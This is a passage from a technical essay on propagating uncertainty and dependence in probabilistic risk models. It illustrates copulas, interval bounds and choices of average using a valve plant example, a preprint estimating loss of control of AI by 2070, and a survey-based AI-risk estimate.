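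Dependence between the steps in a chain further widens the already wide range of their product. For the four steps that are each uncertain by a factor of 3, a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale raises the uncertainty of the product from a factor of 9 to about 32. If the steps are perfectly correlated, the factor is 81, and the chance that all four are at or above their 95th percentiles is 5%, compared with about 6 in a million if they are independent.

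### Rank correlation and copulas

Many estimates are partly dependent. For example, two experts may have read some of the same papers, or two failure rates may come from overlapping records. The analyst then needs a way to draw inputs that preserves this dependence.

For a product of two inputs, the effect on the mean depends only on their ordinary correlation ρ:

E[ab] = μ(a) × μ(b) + ρ × σ(a) × σ(b)

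A correlation of 0.5 between the estimates for the two valves, both with and without the defect, gives the plant a mean of 0.55%, halfway between the figures for separate and shared draws. But ordinary correlation is awkward for skewed inputs because it measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. If one input is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four rounds and the other is 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, they always rise together, but their correlation is only 0.82.

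Rank correlation avoids this by replacing each value with its place in the order. The two inputs then both become 1, 2, 3, 4, and their rank correlation is exactly 1. Without ties, the formula for n rounds is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks in a round. If five rounds have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one input and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for the other, the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. It ranges from −1 to 1, and changing an input to a logarithmic scale has no effect on it. It is also easy to build into Latin hypercube sampling. The computer arranges each input's values so that the ranks have the desired correlation, where it would otherwise shuffle them at random.

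A rank correlation still doesn't determine how two inputs vary together. A copula does. It is a joint distribution for the percentiles of the inputs, and it contains no information about the inputs' own distributions. As Perrier explains, Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution F can be written in terms of the individual distributions and a copula C:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

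This lets an analyst choose a distribution for each input first and decide on the dependence afterwards. With the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from correlated bell curves, drawing two inputs takes three steps:

1. Draw two numbers from standard bell curves with a chosen correlation. They might be 1.0 and 0.4.
2. Convert each number into its percentile on the bell curve, here the 84th and the 66th.
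3. Read off the value at that percentile of each input's own distribution. If both inputs follow Beta(1, 9), the values are 0.185 and 0.112.

Other copulas can have nearly the same rank correlation but behave differently at the extremes. The Gumbel copula ties high values together more tightly than low ones, and the Clayton copula does the reverse. If two inputs have a rank correlation of about 0.7 and one is in its top 1%, the chance that the other is also in its top 1% is about 27% with a Gaussian copula and 59% with a Gumbel. For a catastrophe that happens only if several safeguards are much worse than expected, the choice of copula can matter as much as the correlation, and there are usually too few data on the extremes to show which copula is right. An analyst who can't justify any particular copula can calculate limits that hold for every form of dependence.

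Perrier models the introduction of AI at one stage of a business's work by changing the distribution for that stage, or the copula's parameter if the analyst expects AI to alter how the stages vary together. A dependence estimated from past records may therefore no longer hold after the business introduces AI.

The number of correlations rises quickly with the size of the model, because n inputs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five inputs make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection, so estimates for different steps of an attack should rise and fall together.

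Yet Jackson and colleagues also warn that modelling the dependence can introduce inputs so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. They see this as an argument for models with few parameters. The correlations also constrain one another, so forty-five separate guesses may well be inconsistent. For example, if A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has one of 0.9 with C, the correlation between A and C can't be lower than 0.62.

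An analyst can reduce the work by modeling why the estimates move together. If ten estimates all depend on how capable AI systems become, the analyst can add capability to the model as an uncertain input and estimate how strongly each of the ten responds to it. This requires ten numbers and a distribution for capability instead of 45 correlations, which are harder for experts to discuss. The method leaves out any dependence that has another source.

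### The effect on a model of losing control of AI

A preprint posted in June 2026, which had not been peer reviewed, shows how much the assumption can matter. It uses a bowtie diagram to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The diagram joins a fault tree of causes on the left to an event tree of consequences on the right at a central event, which here is the loss of control.

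On the left are six threats, which include recursive self-improvement, deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals) and malicious misuse. Each threat has two or three barriers that might stop it. The probability of a pathway is the base rate of the threat multiplied by the failure probability of each barrier. For recursive self-improvement, the most likely values give

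0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0162

The three barriers are containment, limits on computing power and alignment techniques. The model adds up the probabilities of the six pathways as if no two could occur together. This assumption makes little difference, since the sum at the most likely values is 12.4% and treating the pathways as independent would give 11.8%.

All 23 inputs on this side have triangular distributions, and the simulation draws each independently. After 1,000 rounds, the median probability of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%. That range is very narrow for an event that has never happened. The preprint contrasts it with a range of 10% to 80% from a survey of experts.

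The paper states its independence assumption and acknowledges that the model may underestimate correlated failures. It interprets the narrow range as a sign of "robustness in the model's outputs under the given assumptions". That wording is accurate, but the range is narrow mostly because the assumptions let errors cancel across six pathways of similar size.

The list of inputs gives reasons to doubt that the estimates are independent. Limits on computing power appear in three pathways with the same distribution, but the simulation draws a new value for each. In a single round, the same limits can therefore be fairly reliable against one threat and unreliable against another. Alignment techniques also appear three times, and interpretability and international governance twice each, so the 17 barrier inputs describe only 11 different barriers. The notes for five of the six threat rates cite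 the same 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. If that report is too pessimistic, all five rates are probably too high.

The published inputs are detailed enough to recalculate the range under other assumptions. Apart from the published figures in the first row, everything in this table is arithmetic from those inputs:

| Assumption about the inputs | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|
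| All independent, as published | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All independent, recalculated | about 11.1% to 14.8% |
| Each repeated barrier drawn once per round | about 10.7% to 15.2% |
| The six threat rates move together, barriers fixed at their most likely values | 9.6% to 16.4% |
| All 23 inputs move together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

The recalculated range for independent inputs is slightly wider than the published one, and sampling error from 1,000 rounds wouldn't fully explain the difference. The preprint doesn't make the cause clear, but the difference is small compared with the effect of dependence. Drawing each repeated barrier only once also has little effect, since no barrier appears twice in the same pathway. The range becomes much wider when different threats and different barriers vary together.

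If every input moves together, the 90% range is 6.4% to 23.5%, about five and a half times as wide as the published one. That is an extreme assumption, and the truth is probably somewhere between it and independence, so it would be wrong to treat this range as the correct one. Under the triangular distributions, the result cannot fall below 4.3%, which comes from setting every input to its lowest permitted value, or above 30.1%, which comes from setting every input to its highest.

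A sensitivity test in the preprint gives a similar result. Moving all six threat rates from their lowest values to their highest raised the probability of losing control from 8.2% to 17.9%. Those figures come from the ends of the distributions, not from percentiles, but the preprint treats every one of these rates as possible, and moving the six together gives a range three times as wide as the published one.

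They also suggest that the slight skew of the results towards high values reflects the possibility of correlated or cascading failures. It can't, because the simulation contains no such failures. Multiplying independent inputs is enough to produce this kind of skew.

So far the recalculation has changed only how the estimates vary together, which leaves the centre of the results almost where it was. Even if all the inputs move together, the mean rises by less than one percentage point. A common cause among the barriers would have a larger effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is capable enough to defeat every barrier in its way, and that the barriers otherwise fail independently, at rates low enough to leave each barrier's overall failure probability unchanged. The 20% is invented for illustration. All three barriers against recursive self-improvement then fail with a probability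 of

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.3125) = 0.231

The preprint's figure is 0.108. Making the same change in all six pathways raises the sum at the most likely values from 12.4% to 22.2%, far above the top of the published range, even though every number in the preprint's table of inputs stays the same.

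## Calculating with bounds when no distribution can be defended

Every simulation so far needed a distribution for each uncertain input. An analyst with no evidence about a probability often enters a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which treats every value as equally likely and seems to require no assumptions.

### What a uniform distribution assumes

Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and the analyst has no idea how probable each step is once the earlier ones have happened. She draws all four probabilities independently from uniform distributions and multiplies them. The product has a mean of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, a median of about 2.5%, and an 80% chance of being below 10%. She now seems fairly confident that the catastrophe is unlikely, although she started with no evidence.

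The result also depends on how many steps she used to describe the catastrophe:

| Number of steps | Mean of the product | Chance that it lies below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Ferson (2014) points out the same effect in *Uncertainty*, a set of slides for a United States advisory board on biosecurity. He notes that a calculation's answer gets tighter as it includes more grossly uncertain inputs, and asks where this certainty comes from. In the four-step case, some of it comes from drawing each step independently. If all four steps shared a single draw, the mean would be 20% and the chance of a result below 10% would fall to 56%. The rest comes from the uniform distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and so halves the product on average at every step.

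A uniform distribution also depends on the choice of scale. Someone who knows nothing about a safeguard's failure probability p also knows nothing about p², but she can't give both a uniform distribution. If p is uniform, p² is below 0.25 half the time, not the quarter of the time that a uniform distribution would give.

The convention of assuming a uniform distribution goes back to Laplace, who argued that any other distribution would imply extra information about which values are more likely. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya reply in *Whereof one cannot speak* that "the probabilities are equal" is a stronger claim than "the probabilities are unknown". The uniform is only one of infinitely many distributions that lie between a given minimum and maximum. They accept that it may be the best single distribution for expressing ignorance, but deny that any single distribution can express it fully.

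### Ignorance and variability

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) argue in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* that analysts should use probability theory for uncertainty that comes from variability and intervals for uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Variability is real variation, such as the differences between valves from one factory. Ignorance is a lack of knowledge about a quantity, for example because of a systematic measurement error.

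The choice between shared and separate draws for two safeguards depended on the same distinction. Real differences between valves average out across many plants, but ignorance about a failure probability that all the valves share does not.

Kaplan and Garrick also separated a frequency from the uncertainty about it, but they expressed the uncertainty as a probability distribution. A simulation with an outer loop for ignorance and an inner loop for variability does the same. Ferson and Ginzburg object that the outer loop often requires assumptions that nobody can justify.

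### Interval arithmetic

An interval gives the lowest and highest values a quantity could have, but not which values in between are more likely. For numbers that are never negative, the analyst adds or multiplies two intervals by combining the two lower ends and the two upper ends. In subtraction, the smallest difference is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the largest is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. For example, [0.5, 0.6] − [0.1, 0.3] = [0.5 − 0.3, 0.6 − 0.1] = [0.2, 0.5].

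Four steps with probabilities anywhere in [0, 1] have a product in [0, 1]. The analyst put in no information and gets none out.

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, describes asking an email list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two quantities when one lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the other lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the interval answer, 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third suggested a probabilistic method, usually a simulation with uniform inputs. Such a simulation gives the same limits but makes values near the middle more likely than values near the ends, which nothing in the problem supports.

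For the plant with two valves, suppose the analyst can defend only these intervals: 0.05 to 0.2 for the initiating event, 0.1 to 0.4 for the defect, 0.3 to 0.7 for the failure of a defective valve, and 0.02 to 0.1 for the failure of a sound one. Setting every input to its lowest value and then to its highest gives the limits of the outcome probability:

0.05 × (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.02²) = 0.0005

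0.2 × (0.4 × 0.7² + 0.6 × 0.1²) = 0.040

The outcome probability is therefore between about 0.05% and 4%. This range is the same whether the two valves share one unknown failure probability or have separate ones, because its limits come from setting both low or both high. The interval from 4.3% to 30.1% for the preprint on losing control of AI is of the same kind.

Interval arithmetic can give too wide an interval when an input appears more than once in a formula. Suppose two independent failures have probabilities a and b, each between 0.05 and 0.5. The probability of at least one failure is a + b − ab, which interval arithmetic evaluates as [0.1, 1] − [0.0025, 0.25] = [−0.15, 0.9975]. The lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a probability, because the calculation uses low values of a and b in the sum and high values of the same a and b in the product. *Dependence in probabilistic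 modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) recommends rewriting the formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where each input appears once. This gives the correct interval, 0.0975 to 0.75.

### Fréchet limits for unknown dependence

Sometimes the analyst knows how likely each failure is but not how the failures depend on each other. For events with probabilities a and b, the Fréchet limits cover every possible form of dependence:

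max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

The upper limit in the first line holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. For the lower limit, P(A or B) equals a + b − P(A and B) and can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least a + b − 1. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no narrower limits are possible without information about how the events depend on each other.

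Each valve fails with a probability of 14%, so the probability that both fail is between 0 and 14%, and the probability that at least one fails is between 14% and 28%. If the initiating event is independent of the valves, the outcome probability is between 0 and 1.4% for the plant that needs only one working valve, and between 1.4% and 2.8% for the plant that needs both. The correct figures, 0.52% and 2.28%, fall within these limits. If the analyst also doesn't know how the initiating event relates to the valves, the upper limit for both plants rises to 10%, the probability of the initiating event.

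Partial knowledge narrows the limits. Valves of the same make probably fail together at least as often as independent valves would. If the analyst can be sure of this, the lower limit on the probability that both fail rises from 0 to 0.14², or 0.0196. The outcome probability is then between 0.196% and 1.4% for the first plant and between 1.4% and 2.6% for the second.

For any n events, the probability that all of them happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities and at least their sum minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. In the preprint on losing control of AI, the most reliable of the three barriers against recursive self-improvement fails with a most likely probability of 0.4. Unless we assume independence, the probability that all three fail can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. With the threat's base rate at 0.15, this pathway contributes between 0 and 6%, compared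 with 1.62% in the preprint.

An analyst doesn't need these limits if each probability is already conditional on the earlier steps, because multiplying them then gives the exact joint probability, however the steps depend on each other. The four-step example uses such conditional probabilities, so its uncertainty comes entirely from the inputs.

### Probability boxes

Analysts often know more about an input than its lowest and highest values, but not enough to choose a distribution. They can describe such an input with a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that enclose its cumulative distribution. The cumulative distribution gives the probability that the input is at or below each value. An interval is a p-box for which only the lowest and highest values are known. If the two curves coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer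 Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) therefore treats intervals and distributions as special cases of p-boxes, so that both can be combined in one calculation.

Suppose the analyst knows only that a failure probability p lies between 0 and 1 and that the mean of her distribution for it should be 0.1. The chance that p is 0.4 or higher is then at most 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. It reaches 25% if she puts that share of the probability at exactly 0.4 and the rest at 0, and any larger share would raise the mean above 0.1. Under Beta(1, 9), which has the same mean, the chance is only 1%. Calculating the upper bound for every threshold gives one side of the box.

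The shape of the distribution also matters for redundant safeguards that share the same unknown failure probability p. Beta(1, 9) gave a mean probability of 0.018 that two such safeguards both fail and 0.0014 that four all fail. If the analyst knows only that the mean of p is 0.1, the first figure can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1 and the second anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. Both reach 0.1 when p is either 0 or 1, so that the safeguards all work or all fail. Most of the apparent precision for four safeguards came from choosing a beta distribution.

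P-boxes can also allow for unknown dependence between quantities whose distributions are known. One example in Ferson's 1996 paper is the probability that the product of two lognormal quantities, with medians of 2 and 5, exceeds 14. A simulation with independent draws gives 6.5%. With no assumption about dependence, the probability is between 0 and 25%. Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 doesn't generally reveal the full range. In this example, perfect positive dependence gives only about 13%, while the 25% comes from a more intricate pattern of dependence that places as many of the products as possible just above 14.

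Bounds can also cover some uncertainty about the structure of the graph. When an analyst could not tell whether the plant needed one valve or both, averaging the two graphs gave 1.4%, which is correct for neither. Ferson notes that some researchers consider it nonsensical to average theories that can't both be true. Reporting the range from 0.52% to 2.28% avoids this problem, provided that one of the two graphs is right.

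### Credal networks

A credal network applies the same idea to a whole event graph. *Logical Credal Networks* (2021) defines it as having the same nodes and arrows as a Bayesian network, but with a set of permitted probabilities, usually an interval, for each table entry. The network therefore represents a set of joint distributions, and the analyst looks for the lowest and highest probabilities of the outcome across that set.

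With the plant's intervals, the bounds are again about 0.05% and 4%. We can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If valve A has failed, the probability of the defect is between 25% and 96%. It is lowest when the defect is rare and sound valves are fairly unreliable, and highest when the defect is common and sound valves are very reliable.

Most credal networks specify each set of probabilities separately, so choosing a value in one interval doesn't restrict the others. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) defends this because linked sets cause difficulties with conditional independence. But an analyst who is sure that a defective valve is at least ten times as likely to fail as a sound one can't express this with separate intervals, so her bounds may be wider than her knowledge justifies.

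Independence can mean different things when probabilities are imprecise, and *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) distinguishes two main concepts. Under strong independence, the events are independent in each of the extreme distributions that define the set of possible distributions. Epistemic independence requires only that learning about one event leaves the bounds on the other's probability unchanged, and it can produce wider bounds. Exact calculation may also be impractical. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) gives an example with 3³⁰ combinations of extreme values, more than 200 trillion.

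### The dispute over precise and imprecise probabilities

The practical objection to bounds is that they are often too wide to guide a choice, as when a probability is bounded only between 0 and 1. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya acknowledge that their method gives no specific answer and can't represent a belief that the truth is more likely to be in one part of the range than another. An analyst with such a belief has to discard it.

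Bayesians have a more basic objection. They define a probability as a person's degree of belief, so they treat uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance as the same kind. They also argue that people can't avoid acting on some probability. If a catastrophe at the plant would cost $1 billion and a $10 million modification would prevent it, the modification lowers expected cost when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. Whatever interval the analyst reported, the owner's choice to install it or not treats the probability as above or below 1%. A Bayesian could add that the four-step result isn't a paradox. If 6.25% seems too low to the analyst, she never believed that each step had an even chance, and she should change the inputs.

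Ferson replies that wide bounds are the right result when uncertainty is huge, and that anyone who finds them too wide should add the missing information. If there is none, a narrower answer would mislead people. For the plant, the interval from 0.05% to 4% means an expected loss of about $0.5 million to $40 million. A $200,000 modification is worthwhile at every probability in the interval and a $60 million one at none, so neither decision requires further study of the valves. For a $10 million modification, the evidence doesn't settle the choice, which a single probability of 0.52% would not have shown.

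The owner still has to decide about the $10 million modification. Ferson suggests studying the most important inputs further or using another criterion within the bounds, such as guarding against the worst case. Peter Walley, a leading theorist of imprecise probability, interprets bounds in a way that distinguishes guarding against the worst case from choosing a probability of 4%, which a Bayesian may consider the same thing. In his interpretation, the lower probability of an event is the highest price a person would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell that bet. A cautious owner may therefore use 4% when deciding on a safeguard and 0.05% when offered a bet that pays out after a catastrophe. No single probability explains both choices, but Walley doesn't consider the gap between the buying and selling prices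 irrational.

Ferson's argument is strongest for events that happen repeatedly. He says that it relies on treating probabilities as frequencies, and he concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no observed frequency that a distribution could misrepresent, so the case for bounds depends more on an interpretation like Walley's.

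Bounds still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the ends of each interval, and the guarantee fails if a true value lies outside its interval. But they make clear how much evidence a conclusion requires. If the analyst can show that none of the four steps has a probability above 0.9, the catastrophe has a probability of at most 66%. To guarantee a probability of at most 6.25%, the mean she got from uniform distributions, she could show that none of the steps has a probability above 0.5.

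## What the output range means and how to compare it with a risk limit

The simulation of the plant with two valves gave an output range from about 0.02% to 1.9%. This means only that 90% of the simulated outcome probabilities fall inside that range, given the graph and input distributions used.

### What the 90% refers to

A confidence interval is calculated from data. If 2 valves out of 20 fail in a test, the standard exact method gives a 90% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 28% for the failure probability. The 90% means that over many such tests, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the true value. The narrow range in the preprint on losing control of AI isn't based on a sample of AI systems that did or didn't escape control. Repeating its simulation would give nearly the same range every time, however far the true probability was from that range.

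An output range resembles a 90% credible interval, a range that a person is 90% confident contains some quantity. It is one if the analyst is sure that her graph is right and the input distributions, including any dependence between them, express her beliefs. Few analysts can be that sure of a graph. If an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that her graph is right, her confidence that the outcome probability lies in the range should be at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. It could be as high as 92%, but only if every alternative graph would also put the outcome probability inside the range.

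How often the computer draws a low value for a step depends on the distribution the analyst chose, not on a count of possible worlds in which that step is unlikely. The range therefore does not describe 90% of possible worlds.

### Three averages of the same results

An analyst who wants one number from a simulation can choose among several averages, which may be far apart. Suppose the simulated outcome probability is 0.1%, 0.5% or 10%, each equally often.

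- The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three, or 3.5%.
- The median is the middle value, 0.5%.
- The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, or 0.8%.

Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), and convert the result back into a probability. For small probabilities, the result is close to the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, and here it is also 0.8%. But averaging the odds treats an event and its opposite alike, so 1% and 99% average to 50%.

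Only the arithmetic mean is the probability that the event happens. In 3,000 repetitions, 1,000 at each of the three values, we would expect 1 + 5 + 100 = 106 catastrophes, or 3.5% of the repetitions. The median and the geometric mean describe where the results lie, and for a lognormal distribution they are equal.

### A method from the Fermi paradox

A dispute over these averages began with *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which considers why we see no sign of other civilisations when common estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates come from the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors, such as the share of suitable planets on which life arises.

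*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives an invented example in which a star's chance of producing a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its mean of 0.1 makes that chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of it having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If a simulation draws the nine factors at random, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, because the draws that give thousands offset the many that give almost none.

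For the real question, Sandberg and his co-authors collected published estimates of each factor. In each round, their simulation picks one estimate per factor at random and multiplies them together. They call each product a synthetic point estimate.

The 21.45% is itself an arithmetic mean. If each star has a probability p of producing a civilisation, the chance that N stars produce none is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the simulation averages that chance over the draws of p. When N is 100 billion, the chance falls so steeply as p rises that its average is very different from its value at the average p. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the simulation averages p directly, so the average risk is the same as the risk at the average p.

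### The claim that most simulated worlds are safe

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) uses this sampling method to estimate the probability that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) permanently disempowers humanity. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built. The fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction significantly.

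Froolow used the six-step argument from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report but couldn't use its estimate of about 5%, because that covered the period to 2070 and included the chance that nobody builds such AI by then. Froolow therefore surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. Each answer is conditional on the steps before it:

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
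| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages are geometric means of odds, and their product is 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the product was 29.6%, mostly because they put the fifth step at 75.9%.

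Froolow then ran 5,000 rounds, each picking one respondent's answer at random for every step. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of them were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people overestimate the risk because they overlook how much one low answer reduces the product. For example, four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step can't raise that, even at 100%.

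This correctly explains why the median is low, but it doesn't lower the mean. Critics replied that a bet on a single event should be based on the mean. One of them described a game in which a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, which she considers equally likely. Her chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and over many games, each with a new second coin, she would win 25% of the time. If she gains $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise, she makes $5 per game on average. If she instead used the geometric mean of the odds, she would put her chance of winning at about 9%, expect to lose about $11 per game, and refuse to play.

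Another critic noted that 7.6% of the simulated results were above 35%. These results alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.66% to the probability of catastrophe, already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the results was 9.65%. For the contest, then, whether the estimate was above or below 3% depended on the choice of average.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox also favours the arithmetic mean. Froolow quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but an empty universe would be no surprise because it has a probability of 50%. That is the arithmetic mean of the chances of an empty universe after heads (0%) and after tails (100%), whereas their geometric mean is 0%.

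### Where the 1.6% comes from

Commenters asked Froolow for further calculations. Together with the essay's own figures, they show how much depends on the order of averaging and multiplying:

| Calculation from the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 rounds | 9.65% |
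| Geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 rounds | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own product, then the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each respondent's own product, then the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The second and third results agree, apart from sampling error, as they should when a simulation draws its inputs independently. Allowing for uncertainty therefore did not change the mean. The fall from 18.7% to 9.74% comes from averaging each step differently, and the further fall to 1.6% comes from taking a geometric mean of the simulated results.

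The fifth result, 17.3%, is nearly twice the mean of the simulation. Gaps in the survey data may explain part of the difference, but respondents who gave a high answer to one question also tended to give high answers to others, and a simulation that picks a new respondent for every step loses that correlation. One critic imagined a forecaster who gives each of the six steps 10% and another who gives each 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 2.6%, because nearly every round includes a few of the 10% answers. Froolow acknowledged that correlated answers are a weakness of the method, but judged the correlations in the survey too small to overturn its conclusion.

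The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Froolow left out the highest and lowest 10% of the answers to each question, the geometric mean was about 7%.

Froolow told critics that the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable default, but expressed only a weak preference for it. There is a case for using it to pool several people's forecasts of the same event, and its supporters cite two large comparisons in which it outperformed the arithmetic mean. But averaging over one's own uncertainty is a different task. One critic, who accepted the geometric mean for pooling forecasts, recommended pooling the answers for each input, running the simulation, and then taking the arithmetic mean of the results. Froolow mainly answered that the essay is about the distribution, and that what matters most in it is lost in any single number.

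### What the spread is good for

Froolow illustrated this with a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that an electrician named Smith did bad work on some houses. Any house Smith wired has a 50% chance of fire, and any other house has a 1% chance. For the overall chance to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses in the area.

The owner's probability of a fire is still 10%, and an insurer who can't tell the houses apart should base the premium on that figure. But it is now worth finding out who wired the house. Suppose a fire would cost $200,000 and rewiring costs $15,000 and reduces the chance of fire to 1%. Over one year, doing nothing has an expected cost of $20,000 and rewiring has one of $17,000, so an owner who knows nothing more should rewire. If she could first look up the electrician, she would rewire only a house that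 Smith had worked on, and her expected cost would be

0.18 × $17,000 + 0.82 × $2,000 ≈ $4,800

She should therefore be willing to pay up to about $12,000 to learn the electrician's name. If every house in the area had the same 10% chance of fire, the name would be worth nothing to her. Froolow applied the same reasoning to AI risk and urged people who fund work on it to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

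The lesson holds only if the spread represents something that people can find out. One critic pointed out that a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball can arise in many ways. A first draw might choose with equal probability between urns with risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, or between urns with risks of 1% and 19%. Or it might give a 10% chance of an urn with a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of one with a 0.1% risk. The danger to the person drawing is the same in all three cases, even though 90% of the "worlds" are almost perfectly safe in the third case and none are in the first.

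An owner can check whether Smith wired the house. Similarly, when survey respondents disagree about whether an AGI would gain power over everyone, some of the disagreement may concern facts that research could settle, but some may concern choices that governments and companies haven't made yet. No study can reveal those choices in advance, but people may be able to influence them. A policy that changes which level of risk we face is worth most when the possible levels differ greatly, so a large share of low-risk simulations isn't by itself a reason to expect little from safety work.

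### A limit of 1%

Suppose a regulator allows a project only if its probability of catastrophe is at most 1%. An analyst's simulation gives a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the natural-log scale. (Only about 0.02% of this distribution lies above 1, so the impossible values hardly matter.) The other figures follow:

mean = 0.5% × e^(1.5² / 2) = 0.5% × 3.08 = 1.5%

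95th percentile = 0.5% × e^(1.645 × 1.5) = 0.5% × 11.8 = 5.9%

There is a 32% chance that the probability exceeds the limit, which is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds ln(2) / 1.5 = 0.46. The project passes if the regulator compares the median with the limit, but not if she uses the mean.

A second project has a higher median of 0.9% but a standard deviation of only 0.3 on the log scale:

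| Measure | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5%, passes | 0.9%, passes |
| Mean | 1.5%, fails | 0.94%, passes |
| 95th percentile | 5.9%, fails | 1.5%, fails |
| Chance of exceeding 1% | 32% | 36% |

The second project's risk is more likely to exceed the limit, but would exceed it only slightly. The first project's risk could be many times the limit, and the mean reflects this possibility. If the regulator approved 100 independent projects like the first, she should expect about 1.5 catastrophes, three times as many as she would predict from the median. The mean is the right measure for a regulator who wants to limit the expected number of catastrophes.

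A regulator who wants to be confident that each project meets the limit needs to compare a high percentile with it instead. Requiring the 95th percentile to be at most 1% is the same as allowing at most a 5% chance that the risk exceeds the limit. If the first project's spread stayed the same, its median would have to fall to 0.085%. This rule rejects the second project, although its mean is within the limit. Its developer could pass either by reducing the risk or by gathering evidence that narrows the range.

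The mean depends heavily on the upper tail, which is usually the part the analyst knows least about. In the first project, the top 5% of results account for 44% of the mean. If the standard deviation on the log scale were 1 instead of 1.5, the mean would be 0.8% and the project would pass. At 2, the mean would be 3.7%. The project passes only if the standard deviation is below about 1.18, at which the 95th percentile is seven times the median. Two projects with the same median can therefore get different verdicts because of an assumption about spread that may have little evidence behind it, and an analyst who reports only the mean hides this. Under the median rule, the spread wouldn't affect the verdict, so a developer would have no reason to investigate how bad the worst plausible case is.

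Dependence between the inputs can change the verdict too, and an analyst who can't defend any distribution can compare the limit with bounds instead.

### What rules and proposals ask of AI developers

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits the companies that sign it to a comparison of this general kind. Signing is voluntary. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive proof. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk.

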